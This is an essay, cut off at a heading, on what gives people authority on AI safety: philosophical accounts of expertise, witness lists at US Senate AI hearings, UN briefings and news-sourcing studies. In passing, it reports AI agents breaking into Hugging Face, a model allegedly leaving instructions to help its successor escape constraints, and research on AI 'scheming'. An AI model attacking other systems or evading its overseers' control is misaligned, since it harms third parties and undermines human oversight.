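# Lab affiliation and academic credentials as sources of authority on AI safety

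## What makes someone count as an expert on AI safety?

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, from the failures of today's products to the possibility that far more capable systems will escape human control. People who speak about it in public draw their authority mainly from lab affiliation and academic credentials. "Labs" are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Lab affiliation means current or former employment at one. Academic credentials cover degrees, peer-reviewed publications, citations, university posts and scientific prizes.

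Suppose a legislative committee holds a hearing on a new model. One witness is an engineer with no doctorate who has spent three years testing unreleased systems at the company that built it. The other is a professor whose papers have thousands of citations and who has never worked there. They disagree about how dangerous the model is. Nobody on the committee can check the technical claims, so the members have to decide how much to believe each witness based on what they can learn about them.

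### Expertise and expert standing

Philosophers studied this problem well before AI safety was a field of any size. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls it the novice/2-experts problem, in which a person with no usable opinions of their own on a subject must choose between two rivals who both claim to know it. He distinguishes two meanings of "expert". In the objective sense, an expert holds more true beliefs and fewer false ones about a subject than the vast majority of people, and has the skill to work out answers to new questions. In the reputational sense, an expert is anyone widely believed to be one, rightly or wrongly.

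Expertise and standing can exist without each other. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, a guide for Australian parliamentarians, retell a case that the sociologist Brian Wynne studied. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, scientists from the British agriculture ministry attributed radioactive contamination of the Cumbrian hills to its fallout. Local sheep farmers suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear plant. Thomas and Buckmaster think the farmers were right and that their knowledge of the hills should have earned them a part in the technical debate, but the ministry gave them no standing.

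Goldman adds that an expert needs a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject, so someone who merely avoids a few of the false beliefs that nearly everyone else holds does not qualify. He distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether advanced AI systems will resist correction, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in his strong sense knows a great deal about both, but someone with a thorough grasp of the secondary questions may also qualify in a weaker sense. The requirement is awkward for AI safety because, on the largest questions about future AI, people can probably verify only the weaker kind of expertise today. Both the engineer and the professor may have it.

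Epistemic authority is a less demanding notion than expertise, and it compares a speaker with a particular listener. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) adopts the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition, under which an authority is in a substantially better position than the listener to reach the truth on some matter, is able and willing to help, and the listener correctly recognises this. So the engineer can be an authority for a senator on one model's test results without being an expert on AI risk in general. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace the listener's own reasons, since mixing in the opinions of a less reliable person only lowers accuracy. Lange prefers to treat the judgement as one weighty reason among others. His rule concerns AI systems, but two of his grounds for withholding deference apply equally to human witnesses. One is that the claim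 lies outside the authority's domain, and the other is that a comparably reliable authority disagrees. The senators at the imagined hearing certainly face such disagreement, and quite possibly claims outside a witness's domain as well.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to choose.

The novice can listen to the arguments, but many of the premises will be what Goldman calls esoteric, which means the novice cannot tell whether they are true. The arguments therefore seldom justify a conclusion directly, though they can do so indirectly. If one speaker answers every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, the novice has some reason to think the first knows more. Goldman calls this a delicate matter, because coaching and polish produce the same impression. Thomas and Buckmaster report that the philosopher David Coady goes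 further, arguing that a speaker with a rebuttal to everything may simply be fixated on a view, since our understanding of the world is imperfect.

The novice can also count heads. Here Goldman gives a proof that simple counting misleads. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *X* an expert who believes it. On learning this, a listener should multiply the odds of *H* by

$$\frac{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid H)}{P(X \text{ believes } H \mid \text{not-}H)}$$

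If a second expert, *Y*, agrees, the listener should multiply the odds again, by

$$\frac{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H)}{P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ \text{not-}H)}$$

Suppose *Y* agrees with *X* about a claim *H* 80% of the time, whether or not *H* is true. The likelihood ratio for *Y*'s agreement is then 0.8/0.8, or 1, so it adds no evidence beyond *X*'s opinion. The same is true of a thousand followers who would agree with *X* regardless. If *Y* instead checks the claim, and would agree 80% of the time when *H* is true but only 20% when it is false, *Y*'s agreement quadruples the odds that *H* is true. The value of *Y*'s agreement therefore depends on whether *Y* would have caught *X*'s mistake.

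Goldman's third kind of evidence is appraisal by other experts, including formal credentials. He puts degrees, professional accreditation and work experience in this category because an institution with a reputation has certified the person's competence. He also treats all of them as a disguised form of agreement, since certifiers pass the trainees who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that the certifiers consider fundamental.

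An expert's interests and biases also matter, because a stake in the answer can lead an expert to lie or can distort a sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which Mark Friedberg and colleagues found that 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Goldman worries more about a bias shared by a whole research community, because every colleague a novice consults will then have it.

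Goldman thinks past track record may be the best evidence of expertise. A novice today cannot say whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. A forecaster whose claims keep coming true in this way must know something. But track records can be hard for novices to check, since a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to research the witnesses' past predictions. Goldman describes his own conclusion as mixed. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing!*, is more pessimistic and recommends abandoning the novice/expert problem, because he doubts that novices who try to solve it will reliably end up with better-justified judgements.

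### Collins and Evans's three criteria

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans ask who should take part in the technical side of a public dispute. Their answer rests on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that can't be written down and that people learn by working among those who have it. They call the ability to do the work contributory expertise. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk fluently about the work without being able to do it, which people gain by spending enough time among practitioners. Reading the journals gives neither, and Collins and Evans warn that it tends to make readers overestimate their understanding.

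An outsider can look for three signs of such expertise: credentials, track record and experience. In Thomas and Buckmaster's account of the ranking, track record is a better guide than credentials because it shows performance and not just training. But both exclude too many people. The sheep farmers had no credentials, and track records are missing in new fields and in fields with deep disputes, where outsiders most need help. In the early years of the climate debate, for example, there were no "climate scientists" to consult. Collins and Evans instead use experience to separate specialists from everyone else. Experience does not guarantee competence, but they hold that a person without it has not met the minimum for judging.

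Goldman counts work experience as one credential among several, while Collins and Evans separate experience from credentials and treat it as the main test of expertise. Much of the argument over lab staff depends on that choice. If a job is a kind of credential, a listener can compare it with a doctorate by asking which institution is harder to get into. If experience is the requirement, a lab engineer meets it immediately, while a professor has to show that years of publishing count as relevant experience. But this requirement only determines who gets to speak. The engineer and the professor may both meet it and still contradict each other, and a reviewer in American Scientist complained that Collins and Evans's book does not tell a juror or an official which fields of expertise are relevant in a given case, or which experts to trust.

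### Whom the criteria favour

Credentials favour academics, but citations only show standing in a particular area, and AI covers many areas. Thomas and Buckmaster describe an economist who takes an interest in the health effects of wind turbines. The economist is a specialist in microeconomics, but in acoustics is just a person who has read some papers. A professor famous for work on computer vision may be in the same position on whether a language model can deceive its testers, and so may a company engineer who specialises in making data centres run faster.

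Lab staff have more relevant experience on questions about how the newest models are built and how they behave. Training such a model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and no university department has those resources. But the same article notes that access varies within companies, and that some employees report having little more of it than academics do. Working for a lab is therefore weak evidence of what someone has seen. Experience of building models also doesn't help much in deciding whether a given risk is worth running, which is the kind of question Thomas and Buckmaster reserve for the public.

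Interests count against lab staff at first sight, since they have salaries, and often shares, that depend on the company's success. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI will be than for claims about its downsides. That is one anonymous account, but it describes the sort of filter that Goldman's drug example would lead one to expect. Academics have less money at stake and are not free of the problem. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on advanced AI, universities among them, and its donors are motivated by the risks. Goldman warns that a research community may overstate its evidence to protect its funding, and the warning applies here as well. (Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, as the article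 discloses.)

Agreement, argument and track record don't automatically favour either company employees or outside researchers. When ten employees have read the same internal test results and answer to the same management, their agreement is closer to one independent opinion than to ten. Safety researchers outside the companies can have a similar problem. In a 2025 critique of research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues aims of its own, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues complained that the alarming papers came mostly from "a small set of overlapping authors". One remedy is to ask people for their independent opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on 17 interviews, held from March 2023 to February 2024, in which specialists were asked to answer from their own model of the world and avoid deferring to others. The interviewer found the field more divided than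 outsiders might infer.

Track records should count for more than they do in judging who is an expert on AI safety. Even a professor of machine learning cannot check a claim about an unreleased model, but outsiders can test it once the company releases the model. Lab staff could therefore, in principle, build a record on short-range claims fairly quickly. Neither lab staff nor academics have much of a record on the long-range claims that matter most to legislators, and only data can show whether either group has forecast AI progress better.

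### A field that grew up outside universities

AI safety has no equivalent of the medical licence to show who is an expert, mostly for historical reasons. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings many of today's researchers credit with bringing them into the field, founded the organisation now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000. Some academics took up the subject early. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published on it in 2003, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley in 2016. But most academics regarded it as "very fringe" until quite recently, David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer.

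People who cared about AI safety built their own institutions. *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) traces how effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, merged with the study of threats to human survival to form a community with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It examines four of the community's practices: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. Members then spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The paper argues that the community's moral convictions and factual claims are fused, and that anyone evaluating the claims has to understand the culture that joined them. It also notes a rival group, usually called AI ethics, which concentrates on documented present-day harms.

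Many safety researchers consider peer review too slow for a field where models change every few months, and other credentials have emerged as substitutes. The AI Alignment Forum, an online venue for research, admits people who have earned the trust of existing members, and its moderators state that working in the field professionally is not enough. Applications to MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years, and the program is now almost as hard to enter as Harvard. A senator probably cannot interpret these credentials as insiders can, which is one drawback of skipping peer review.

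People also disagree about what a credential should certify. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a simple definition of AI safety that includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. They argue that this definition conflicts with how people in the field talk, since many describe its goal in terms of catastrophes from future systems. A scholar of biased hiring software counts as an AI safety expert under the simple definition but not under the narrower usage.

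### People who belong to both groups

Many prominent figures have worked in both academia and AI labs. Geoffrey Hinton divided his time between the University of Toronto and Google until 2023, and Yann LeCun was a professor at New York University while he led AI research at Meta. People in this position have both academic credentials and lab experience, but they also have the conflict of interest that comes with working for a lab.

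Former employees are a second mixed type. Jacob Hilton worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and went on to run the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Its founder, Paul Christiano, had also worked at OpenAI, and later became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body. People who leave a lab lose their salary, though not always their shares or friendships, and their inside knowledge starts going out of date. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier are like three years elsewhere.

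Some company researchers also have records that would earn them a professorship at most universities. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has a doctorate in neuroscience and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Counts of "lab" and "academic" witnesses or quotations can change considerably depending on which group includes Hassabis, Hinton and Hilton.

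## Who is called to advise legislators and governments?

When a legislative committee invites someone to testify, it gives that person expert standing. Witness lists are public, so anyone can count who appears on them, but few people have done so for AI.

The most detailed study, Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), covers six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach first sorted the witnesses by the interest they represented, such as the technology industry, academia, media or government. She then marked passages of testimony and grouped them into themes according to the shared understandings of AI that kept coming up.

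Leach found that witnesses and senators treated AI as a source of tremendous benefits, as something nobody could stop, and as an American project that expressed American values. She argues that senators adopted these ideas from company witnesses, and that this made strong regulation look either impossible or unpatriotic. She also noticed that qualifications tended to disappear as the ideas passed from witnesses to senators. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said at the first hearing that current systems could not cure cancer, but that he hoped AI would one day help to do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

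### Counting the witnesses

Leach writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and that industry supplied "ten of sixteen participants". But her appendix lists 21 people and does not explain the figure of sixteen. She codes eight of the 21 only as technology industry. Adding Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, whom she codes as both academic and industry, makes ten. Marcus was an emeritus professor at New York University and Bengio a professor at the University of Montreal, and both had co-founded AI companies, which may be why they have two codes.

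Sorting the same 21 people by their employer at the time gives a different picture.

| Employer at the time of the hearing | Witnesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 2 | 10% |
| Other technology company | 7 | 33% |
| University or university research centre | 7 | 33% |
| Media company or trade association | 3 | 14% |
| State government | 1 | 5% |
| None listed | 1 | 5% |

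Employees of technology companies were the largest group, at nine of the 21 witnesses (43%), but not a majority. Their share rises to nine of 17 without the hearing on journalism, where three of the four witnesses represented media organisations. Counting everyone whom Leach codes as having any present or past tie to the technology industry brings the total to 13 of 21 (62%). But that group includes William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who came to criticise the company.

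"Industry" also covers much more than frontier developers. The only witnesses who worked for a frontier developer were Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The other industry witnesses came from Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia, Hugging Face (a platform for sharing AI models) and three small firms that make or detect synthetic media. Leach's study is therefore decent evidence that technology companies had easy access to the subcommittee, but weak evidence that the subcommittee preferred lab staff to professors.

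Leach's argument about ideas doesn't depend on the count, but it has other problems. She gives representative quotations for each theme without saying how often each kind of witness expressed it, and some of the senators she quotes spoke before the industry witnesses she compares them to. She quotes Nvidia's William Dally saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, then says that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor, but Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third. Senator Chris Coons's remarks about promoting AI that strengthens democracy against the Chinese system also came from the first hearing. The senators may have got these ideas from industry earlier, but not from the witnesses Leach quotes from later hearings. Also, the largest claim about benefits, that human-level AI has a cash value of $14 quadrillion or more, came from Berkeley's Stuart Russell, whom she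 codes as purely academic.

A remark quoted in *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, is better evidence of influence. At a hearing in September 2023, Blumenthal told the witnesses that he could go through his draft framework for AI legislation and "tie the proposals to specific comments made by Sam Altman or others". Chairs flatter witnesses when they thank them, so the remark shouldn't be given too much weight, but Blumenthal did name Altman rather than one of the professors.

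### How other congressional hearings compare

Ban and colleagues assembled data on 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 congressional hearings from 1961 to 2018, or about ten witnesses per hearing. They found that committees call government officials more often than, for example, nonprofit representatives. The AI hearings, by contrast, averaged three or four witnesses, and the only government official among the 21 witnesses was David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, who spoke about election deepfakes.

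When a Senate committee wanted to learn about COVID-19 in March 2020, it called four federal health officials, including Anthony Fauci, and the chairman emphasized their experience with earlier epidemics. Congress had no comparable group to call on about AI in 2023. The office that became the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation was created only in November of that year, and none of its staff appeared at the three hearings in 2024 either. I suspect this gap explains much of the companies' presence, since Congress needed someone to describe the technology.

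Ban and colleagues also measured how much "analytical information" witnesses gave, meaning falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion. Officials and witnesses from think tanks and research institutions gave the most, while individual citizens without an organisation and representatives of religious bodies gave relatively little. In a set of House hearings on climate change, officials and people from think tanks and universities also cited research extensively. Professors are useful witnesses by this measure, but it doesn't assess whether the testimony was correct, since falsifiable statements can be false.

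Ban and colleagues found that committees seek more analytical testimony when they are exploring a subject, before the majority has a bill to defend. Once there is a bill, they turn more to groups whose support might help pass it. Testimony also becomes less analytical as a committee becomes more polarised. An invitation to testify therefore depends partly on the witness's usefulness to the chair.

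### Two hearings, two reasons for an invitation

The witnesses at the July 2023 hearing, "Principles for Regulation", were Amodei, Bengio and Russell. Amodei came from a lab and the other two from universities, but Amodei also has a doctorate from Princeton and had been a researcher for years before he ran a company.

All three talked mostly about the future. Amodei warned that, on a straightforward extrapolation, AI systems might within two or three years help many more people carry out large biological attacks. He based this on Anthropic's work with biosecurity specialists. Bengio said he had revised his estimate of when AI might match human abilities from decades or longer to between a few years and a couple of decades. Only Amodei drew on a company's tests of its own models, but the professors could address what would happen in 2026 as well as he could.

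Academic credentials got Bengio and Russell invited to the hearing but did not win them the policy argument. Both had signed an open letter in March 2023 that asked AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal acknowledged at the hearing that experts had called for a pause, and said, "I don't think it's going to happen". Leach sees this as a sign that Blumenthal had accepted AI as inevitable. Blumenthal may instead just have been making a prediction about Congress, which proved correct.

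The four witnesses at the subcommittee's September 2024 hearing, "Insiders' Perspectives", were Saunders, Helen Toner, Margaret Mitchell and David Evan Harris. Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre and had sat on OpenAI's board until late 2023, though she was never an employee. Mitchell was chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face and had been a researcher at Google. Harris had a post at Berkeley. Leach codes him as an academic formerly in civil society, which omits his years working on responsible AI at Meta. For Saunders she lists only "Former Member of Technical Staff, OpenAI", so his only credential on the witness list was his past job at the lab.

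These witnesses could tell senators things about the companies that Bengio and Russell could not. Saunders said that weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him and hundreds of colleagues steal its most advanced systems. Toner said that many people inside the leading companies thought the technology they were trying to build could, at worst, cause human extinction. Only someone with access could make Saunders's claim first-hand, and OpenAI could confirm or deny it. His information was getting old, though, since he had left in February of that year. Toner's claim is about what people believe, one of Goldman's secondary questions, and it gives no independent support to the belief itself.

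None of these four witnesses worked for a frontier developer when they testified, but the subcommittee wanted all of them because of what they had done at a technology company. I think counting witnesses by why they were invited is better for judging what gives people standing, while counting them by employer is better for judging whose interests a hearing represents. Leach's "industry" category combines the two, which is the main reason her totals are hard to interpret.

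### What witnesses have to disclose

A committee could deal with some of this by asking witnesses about their interests, as the House of Representatives does under its Truth in Testimony rule. The version adopted in 2021 requires witnesses who do not appear for a government to file a curriculum vitae. They must also disclose any federal grants or contracts, and any money from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing's subject and that they or an organisation they represent received in the previous 36 months. Finally, they must say whether they are fiduciaries, such as directors, officers or advisers, of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

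The rule requires disclosure of public money and formal positions, but not of shares or research grants from companies or private foundations. So a professor whose laboratory runs on a gift from Google can leave it out, and a nonprofit researcher can leave out a salary funded by Coefficient Giving. A former employee who still owns a large amount of OpenAI stock doesn't have to declare it under the fiduciary clause, because owning shares doesn't make someone a director or adviser. Their curriculum vitae would show the old job but not the stock.

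These gaps matter most for people with mixed careers. Everyone at a hearing knows that Altman has an interest in OpenAI's future, but legislators are much more likely to miss a conflict of interest when a witness is listed under a university. The rule also applies only to House committees, so it did not cover any of the six Senate hearings.

### Briefings at the United Nations and the Capitol

The UN Security Council has held a handful of meetings on AI since 2023, and the speakers have varied a lot. In July 2023 it heard from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In December 2024 it heard from LeCun, then at both Meta and New York University, and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford. In September 2025 it heard from two professors, Yejin Choi of Stanford and Bengio.

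Company heads outnumbered academics in September 2026. The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face all addressed the Council, as did Bengio, as co-chair of a scientific panel that the General Assembly had created. Four meetings aren't enough to show that labs are displacing universities, because the country holding the Council's presidency has a large say in the guest list, and that country was different each time. The companies also had a new claim to be heard, since OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face over the summer. Delangue was there at least partly as a victim, and Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026) quotes him telling the Council, "We were attacked by AI".

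The executives asked for global rules. Amodei wanted common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Bengio disagreed with them about why the danger existed. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports him saying that governments should not accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race, because "the race is not a law of nature" and the companies had chosen it. Access to unreleased models helps little with this question, and having a stake in the answer is an obvious handicap, so it was useful to have someone there who did not run a company. Outside experts and former government evaluators had a similar worry about the executives' wider campaign, which they thought was an attempt by OpenAI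 and Anthropic to set the terms of their own safety protocols, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

A week earlier, on 16 September, Hinton had privately briefed members of Congress. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was organising the briefing as a bipartisan event. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) named the other announced speakers as Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. None of the three worked for a frontier developer.

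Geoffrey Hinton told reporters that AI was now designing better AI and that lawmakers had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). He had left Google three years earlier, so his claim about AI designing AI presumably rested on what the companies had published and what current researchers told him. A lab employee would have been better placed to make that claim, but Hinton had a Nobel Prize and a reputation that few lab employees could match.

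Despite that reputation, only one Republican senator attended, according to Fourlis (2026) in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a report for HuffPost Greece. Fourlis also notes that the event was not a hearing, so there were no minutes or sworn testimony. Sanders did not need a committee to hold it, which made it easy for him to arrange and for his colleagues to skip.

### Called to advise or called to answer

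Legislators may also invite witnesses because they suspect them of something. Lab affiliation gets people called for both reasons, so a simple count of appearances won't separate the two.

The New York City Council heard from both kinds of witness at its hearing on 5 October 2026. Three former employees warned the council: Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo from OpenAI. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), Coxon was a little-known engineer until he resigned in public, so the council probably invited him because of how he left rather than his rank.

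Four companies also sent current staff. Julie Menin, the council's speaker, said Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened them with subpoenas (Ya Libnan, *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’*, 2026). Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody, even after a subpoena. The company witnesses testified under oath.

*NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists the witnesses' job titles, which suggest that not all of them were there to share technical knowledge. Logan Graham ran Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, but the witnesses from OpenAI, Google and Meta all worked on policy. Working for OpenAI did not mean that Morgan Dwyer could answer every question about the company. When council members asked her about researchers whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for sharing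 information about rogue agents, she said that she had not been involved and didn't know whether that was the reason, according to *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* (Dugan).

Menin also asked the four to put a number on the worst-case risk. Dwyer said that she did not know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20% because none of those was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best". Coxon had said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI. Dwyer's answer seems defensible to me as policy, and nobody has a reliable way to calculate the number. But a council that wants a number will prefer a witness who offers one, and a company's representative has good reasons not to give one.

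Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, the maker of the chips that frontier developers use, appeared before Congress in December 2026 to answer for his company's conduct. Leaders of two House committees questioned him under oath for nearly 12 hours in a closed session, according to WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026), and the Senate Banking Committee then questioned him in public about how the company's most advanced chips were reaching China. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel testified the day after the closed session and, according to lawmakers, contradicted him. The committees wanted to know what Huang had done, and his undisputed knowledge of chips made it harder for him to plead ignorance.

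Control of the chamber can determine which of the two roles a company plays. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, but only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen, according to Stanciuc's *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. Senator Maggie Hassan plans hearings on AI safety, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). I expect company witnesses to become more common and lawmakers to receive them less warmly.

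### Deals and direct access

Frontier developers can deal with governments directly, without a hearing. In September 2026 Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang signed an accord on AI with President Trump. It is voluntary and relies largely on steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). All six signed as heads of companies, so they could promise to let auditors in. A professor could not have promised that, even if they might have given better advice on what the auditors should test. Companies get a place in this kind of negotiation because they control what the government wants to regulate, regardless of their expertise.

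The accord now has something like a timetable. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force (for "Super Intelligence") told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Executives can also publish their advice. On 30 November Amodei released an essay listing legislative priorities, including outside evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to halt development of models too powerful to contain. He also wanted Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* adds that Anthropic had gone public two weeks earlier. Shareholders now have a direct interest in which of his proposals become law, although several of the proposals would slow Anthropic down.

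Legislators have begun to get evidence that depends on neither group. At Hassan's request, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Within 12 hours, all four had produced information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack. OpenAI replied that the test had used an older version of ChatGPT and that its newer models were safer. Outside testers often face this problem, because a company can always point to a newer model they have not tested.

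Three bills before Congress would go further. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. If one of them passes, a future committee could question a federal official who had tested the model, much as senators questioned Fauci about the virus. Hashim and colleagues call two of the bills the strongest yet, but the Associated Press found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

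## Whom do journalists quote as AI experts?

Newspapers quote far more people about AI than legislative committees invite to testify. A Senate subcommittee picks three or four witnesses for a hearing, whereas a reporter can quote anyone available. Researchers study whom reporters choose using content analysis, in which they collect articles, record who is quoted in each and sort the speakers into categories. Nearly all of these studies cover AI news in general, including stories about new phones, so they give only indirect evidence about whom journalists quote on AI safety.

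### British coverage before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen and Nielsen, 2018) examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Industry supplied 33% of the sources and academics about 17%. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release about the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gives the 33% as a share of articles. But Nielsen's 2024 overview of the research, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, gives it as a share of unique sources, and he worked on the study. The difference matters because a count of unique sources includes Elon Musk only once, although 12% of the articles referred to him.

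Most of the industry sources were chief executives or other senior managers, so the figure is weak evidence of how often reporters spoke to the people who built the systems. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and company initiatives, and a reporter covering a company's new phone will naturally quote the company.

The next year Brennen, Nielsen and two others studied press mentions of academics in the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019). They searched Google Scholar for people who had an academic email address and listed AI or a related technique as their specialism, and took the 150 most cited in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States. Then they counted how often 34 British and 80 American news outlets had mentioned each person in connection with AI between September 1980 and September 2019.

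The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of the news mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the scholars in each country received none. Standing among other academics did not predict which scholars were mentioned most. The ten most cited British scholars had 27.4% of the citations in their sample but only 7.5% of the news mentions, and the ten most cited American scholars had 20.2% and 3.6%.

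Industry affiliation predicted how often journalists mentioned a scholar. The 49 of 300 scholars who had one received 64.8% of all mentions, with 18.3% of the citations. In a regression for count data that held other factors fixed, scholars with an industry affiliation got an estimated 34.6 times as many mentions as those without in Britain, and 20.6 times as many in the United States. The team acknowledges that these multipliers are very uncertain. The raw ratios of mentions per scholar are smaller but still large, at about 8.5 in Britain and 10.7 in the United States.

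The third finding was that women received 6.7% of the mentions, roughly their share of the sample (18 of 300 scholars). In the American part of the model, being a woman was associated with about four times as many mentions. In this sample, the shortage of women in the news therefore mostly reflects a shortage among the most cited researchers.

The second finding could mean that a company job makes a professor famous, but the paper points out that technology companies had also been hiring researchers who were already prominent and offering them dual posts. It quotes a British journalist who said that "every academic in the field ends up working at DeepMind". The method can't separate the two explanations. It appears to give each scholar one affiliation for the whole period, in which case articles from before a professor joined a company count towards the industry total.

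Many of the academics who made up 17% of sources in 2018 may also have had company ties. Everyone in the 2019 sample had a university email address, so a newspaper could truthfully have called any of them an academic. If the academics in the earlier study had company ties as often as those in the 2019 sample, independent academics made up less than 17% of sources.

### Computer scientists as spokespeople

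Canadian reporters also relied on a small group of experts. *Entraîner l'actualité* (Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2023) used software to identify the people and organisations named in 7,244 articles that five Canadian publications ran between 2012 and 2021, and drew on interviews with 14 journalists. Computer scientists who worked on AI were the main group of specialists in the coverage, and no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times over the period.

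In *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*, an English summary of their team's research, Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) report that Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The critic newspapers mentioned most, the physicist Stephen Hawking, appeared 71 times. One journalist explained the preference by asking who could be better placed to talk about AI than "the one who is actually making it". This resembles Collins and Evans's emphasis on experience, except that the journalist used experience to pick a single best source.

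Dandurand and colleagues call scientists such as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton "spokespeople" for a network of universities, companies and government funding bodies. They argue that these scientists lend their reputations to AI coverage, use it to promote their own expectations, and face little accountability if they are wrong. Bengio's technical knowledge got him quoted, but the experts rarely discussed technical matters because journalists considered machine learning too complicated for their readers.

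The description of these men as advocates for AI is out of date. The same article notes that Bengio signed the March 2023 pause letter and warned that AI could destabilise democracy. More recently The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reported one critic's complaint that Bengio and Hinton were chiefly responsible for a negative narrative about AI in Canada. Newsrooms kept featuring the same people after their message reversed, which suggests that they were following particular people more than a particular opinion. Dandurand and colleagues objected to the new message too, because they thought the letter drew attention away from documented harms such as racism and the exploitation of workers, which social scientists would have been better placed to discuss.

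### The "outside expert"

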